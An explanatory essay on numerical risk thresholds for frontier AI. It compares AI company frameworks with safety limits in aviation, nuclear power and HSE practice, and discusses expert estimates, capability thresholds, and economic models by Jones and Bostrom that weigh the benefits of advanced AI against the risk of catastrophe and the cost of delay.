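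OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm to include a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. These figures, which also appear in the California law that the framework is meant to satisfy, determine which events OpenAI has to consider. They do not set a limit on how likely such an event may be before OpenAI must hold a model back. A model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing such an incident and one with a 1 in 10 million chance would both pose a risk of severe harm under this definition.

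HSE's limit for large accidents also starts at about 50 deaths, but it adds a maximum probability of 1 in 5,000 a year. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and accepts only risks within "acceptable levels", with a safety margin. Without a published number for the acceptable level, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would tolerate a probability of 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50.

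### Can anyone measure these probabilities?

The main objection to numerical limits is that nobody can measure the probability of something that has never happened. Aviation engineers can test a part thousands of times and study decades of accidents, but AI developers have no record of AI catastrophes, and their models change every few months. An OECD article on discussions at the 2025 AI Action Summit, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports that participants saw difficulties in setting limits like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. Ziosi and colleagues add that a numerical score can give a false sense of precision.

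This objection is serious, but it counts more against relying on exact estimates than against having a limit. One reply is that a developer only needs to know that the probability is below the limit, not its exact value. The Open University makes this point in its teaching on risk, where a one-in-a-million figure is an upper bound and the actual risk may be much lower, or even zero.

A good upper bound is still hard to get. If 100 models have been released without a catastrophe, the reasoning Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless cars gives an upper bound of about 3% per release, which is 30 times too high to establish a bound of 0.1%. To get a lower bound, a developer has to explain why a catastrophe can't easily happen, for example because the model lacks a necessary ability. That argument worked for older models but is failing for the newest ones. Under a fixed limit, a developer that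 can't produce a low enough bound can't release the model. HSE similarly doesn't treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none, and it asks for stricter precautions when less is known.

Developers can also ask experts to estimate the risk, as safety engineers do for rare events. But AI experts disagree so much that whether a model passes can depend on how their estimates are combined. If five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.1% and the average is about 2.2%. Under a limit of 1%, the model would pass if the developer used the median but fail if it used the average.

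Which experts a company asks also matters. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers had put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the managers, who had a programme to defend, were wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. The engineers were roughly right without many flights to learn from, so expert estimates of rare disasters can be useful.

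In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that companies should publish numerical risk estimates even if they are guesses, largely so that critics can attack them. This is persuasive, because a company that releases a model has already decided that the risk is low enough, and withholding its estimate only makes that decision harder to criticise.

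Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Nuclear regulators do something similar. The US regulator has a target of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. The likelihood of such damage is easier to calculate than the number of people who would die afterwards.

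The example below works backwards from a risk threshold to a capability threshold. A government will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses a model to carry out a biological attack. It believes that ten people a year will seriously try and that the company's safeguards stop 99% of them, so on average 0.1 people a year get the model's full help. Their chance of success must then be no more than:

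0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001

A model therefore reaches the capability threshold when it would give such a person a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If 100 people a year tried, or the safeguards stopped only 90%, the threshold would have to fall to 1 in 10,000.

Today's capability thresholds mostly lack this link to a stated level of risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that the thresholds show whether harm is possible but often ignore outside factors, such as how many people want to cause it. In SaferAI's assessment, ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for monitoring changes in such factors. If the number of would-be attackers rose tenfold, a company could therefore keep the same threshold even though its risk had also risen tenfold.

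In aviation, the regulator sets the ceiling on risk, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators should eventually do the same for AI. Regulators would have little agreed science to draw on. When Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) questioned 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

### Building advanced AI or delaying it

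All these limits concern the danger from AI, but delay also does harm. If advanced AI would cure diseases and make people much richer, then some people would die or stay poor because of the delay. The widest comparison is therefore between building advanced AI soon and waiting.

The economist Charles Jones modelled this choice in "The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" (2024). In the simplest version, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop using AI whenever it likes, after which growth and risk both end and people keep what they have gained. If g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, society should continue for as long as:

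g > δ × v

The left side is the benefit of another year with AI, and the right side is the expected loss. Jones starts with v at 6, so the expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6%, and society should go ahead. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra money. Society should stop when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Jones compares different assumptions about this:

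| Yearly chance of extinction | How quickly extra income loses value | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Slowly | 40 | 55 times higher | 33% |
| 1% | Faster | 4.5 | 1.6 times higher | 4% |
| 2% | Either | 0 | Unchanged | 0% |

In the first row, each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, so people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. In the second, extra money soon matters much less, so they stop using AI after less than five years. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and society should never use AI at all. Nobody knows the yearly risk to within a factor of two, so a government can't use the model to decide what to do. But the model shows which facts and values the decision depends on.

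People should accept much more risk if AI also helps them live longer. Extra income loses value as people get richer, but an extra year of life may be worth about as much as the one before it. Someone who has 40 years left, could have 80 with AI, and cares only about the expected number of years would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death. Jones finds the same tendency in a fuller version of the model.

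The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive today will eventually die without it. The average person has about 40 years left, but could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. By the simplest calculation, building it would then increase life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe were as high as 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

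Bostrom argues that if safety research is progressing quickly, a delay may reduce the risk by enough to outweigh the deaths that occur in the meantime. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer reach a very different conclusion. Their essay appeared in a series for individual authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders want an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They think the most likely result of creating superintelligence is disaster, given the field's present understanding. They suspect that an honest accounting would show an unacceptable risk whether or not one counts the benefits, and say that one doesn't need a detailed assessment to see that disaster is likely. This is in tension with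 their demand that companies quantify their own beliefs, although they could fairly reply that the company creating the danger should bear the burden of proof.

The disagreement is partly about the size of the risk, but more about what a delay would achieve. The table shows what share of the people alive today would live to benefit from superintelligence. It uses invented figures for a 20-year delay, during which a fifth of those people would die.

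| Chance of catastrophe if built now | Chance after the delay | Share who benefit if built now | Share who benefit after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 80% | 68% |
| 20% | 1% | 80% | 79% |
| 95% | 20% | 5% | 64% |
| 95% | 95% | 5% | 4% |

If the risk of disaster is 20%, a 20-year delay does slightly more harm than good to people alive today, even if it almost eliminates that risk. If the risk is 95% and research can reduce it to 20%, the delay gives them nearly 13 times the chance of benefiting. If the risk stays at 95%, waiting achieves nothing. Someone who counts only expected years of life should still prefer building superintelligence to never having it, because 5% of 1,400 years is 70. Believing that disaster is very likely therefore doesn't justify a halt unless one also believes that the delay would make superintelligence safer, or has a different view of what matters.

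One such view is that future generations count. Extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a delay of 20 years would do them very little harm. They would gain from the delay in each of the first three rows. Bostrom made this argument in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", where he estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The 2026 paper reaches a different answer largely because it focuses on what would be best for people who already exist.

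Another argument for a fixed limit is that nobody should risk other people's lives on this scale without their agreement. A patient can choose risky surgery, but a company that builds superintelligence chooses for 8 billion people, many of whom would refuse. HSE's approach fits this principle better than a calculation of average life expectancy does, because its top band rules out some risks whatever the benefits. But if superintelligence really could prevent most deaths, a strict limit of 1 in 10,000 might delay it for decades while about 60 million people died each year.

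ALARP can be applied to shorter delays, since a delay is itself a safety measure. A developer would have to accept one unless the sacrifice involved were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and another six months of testing would reduce its probability by one percentage point. The delay would save 80 million lives on average. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, about 15 million people would die because of the six-month wait, so the developer should wait. If the testing reduced the probability by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives on average, and the developer would have a reasonable case for going ahead, provided the risk was already below the ceiling.

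By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development if other leading companies in several countries did the same. The Future of Life Institute points out that these proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A limit on yearly risk could define when a pause starts and ends, if governments could agree on the limit and on whose risk estimate to use.
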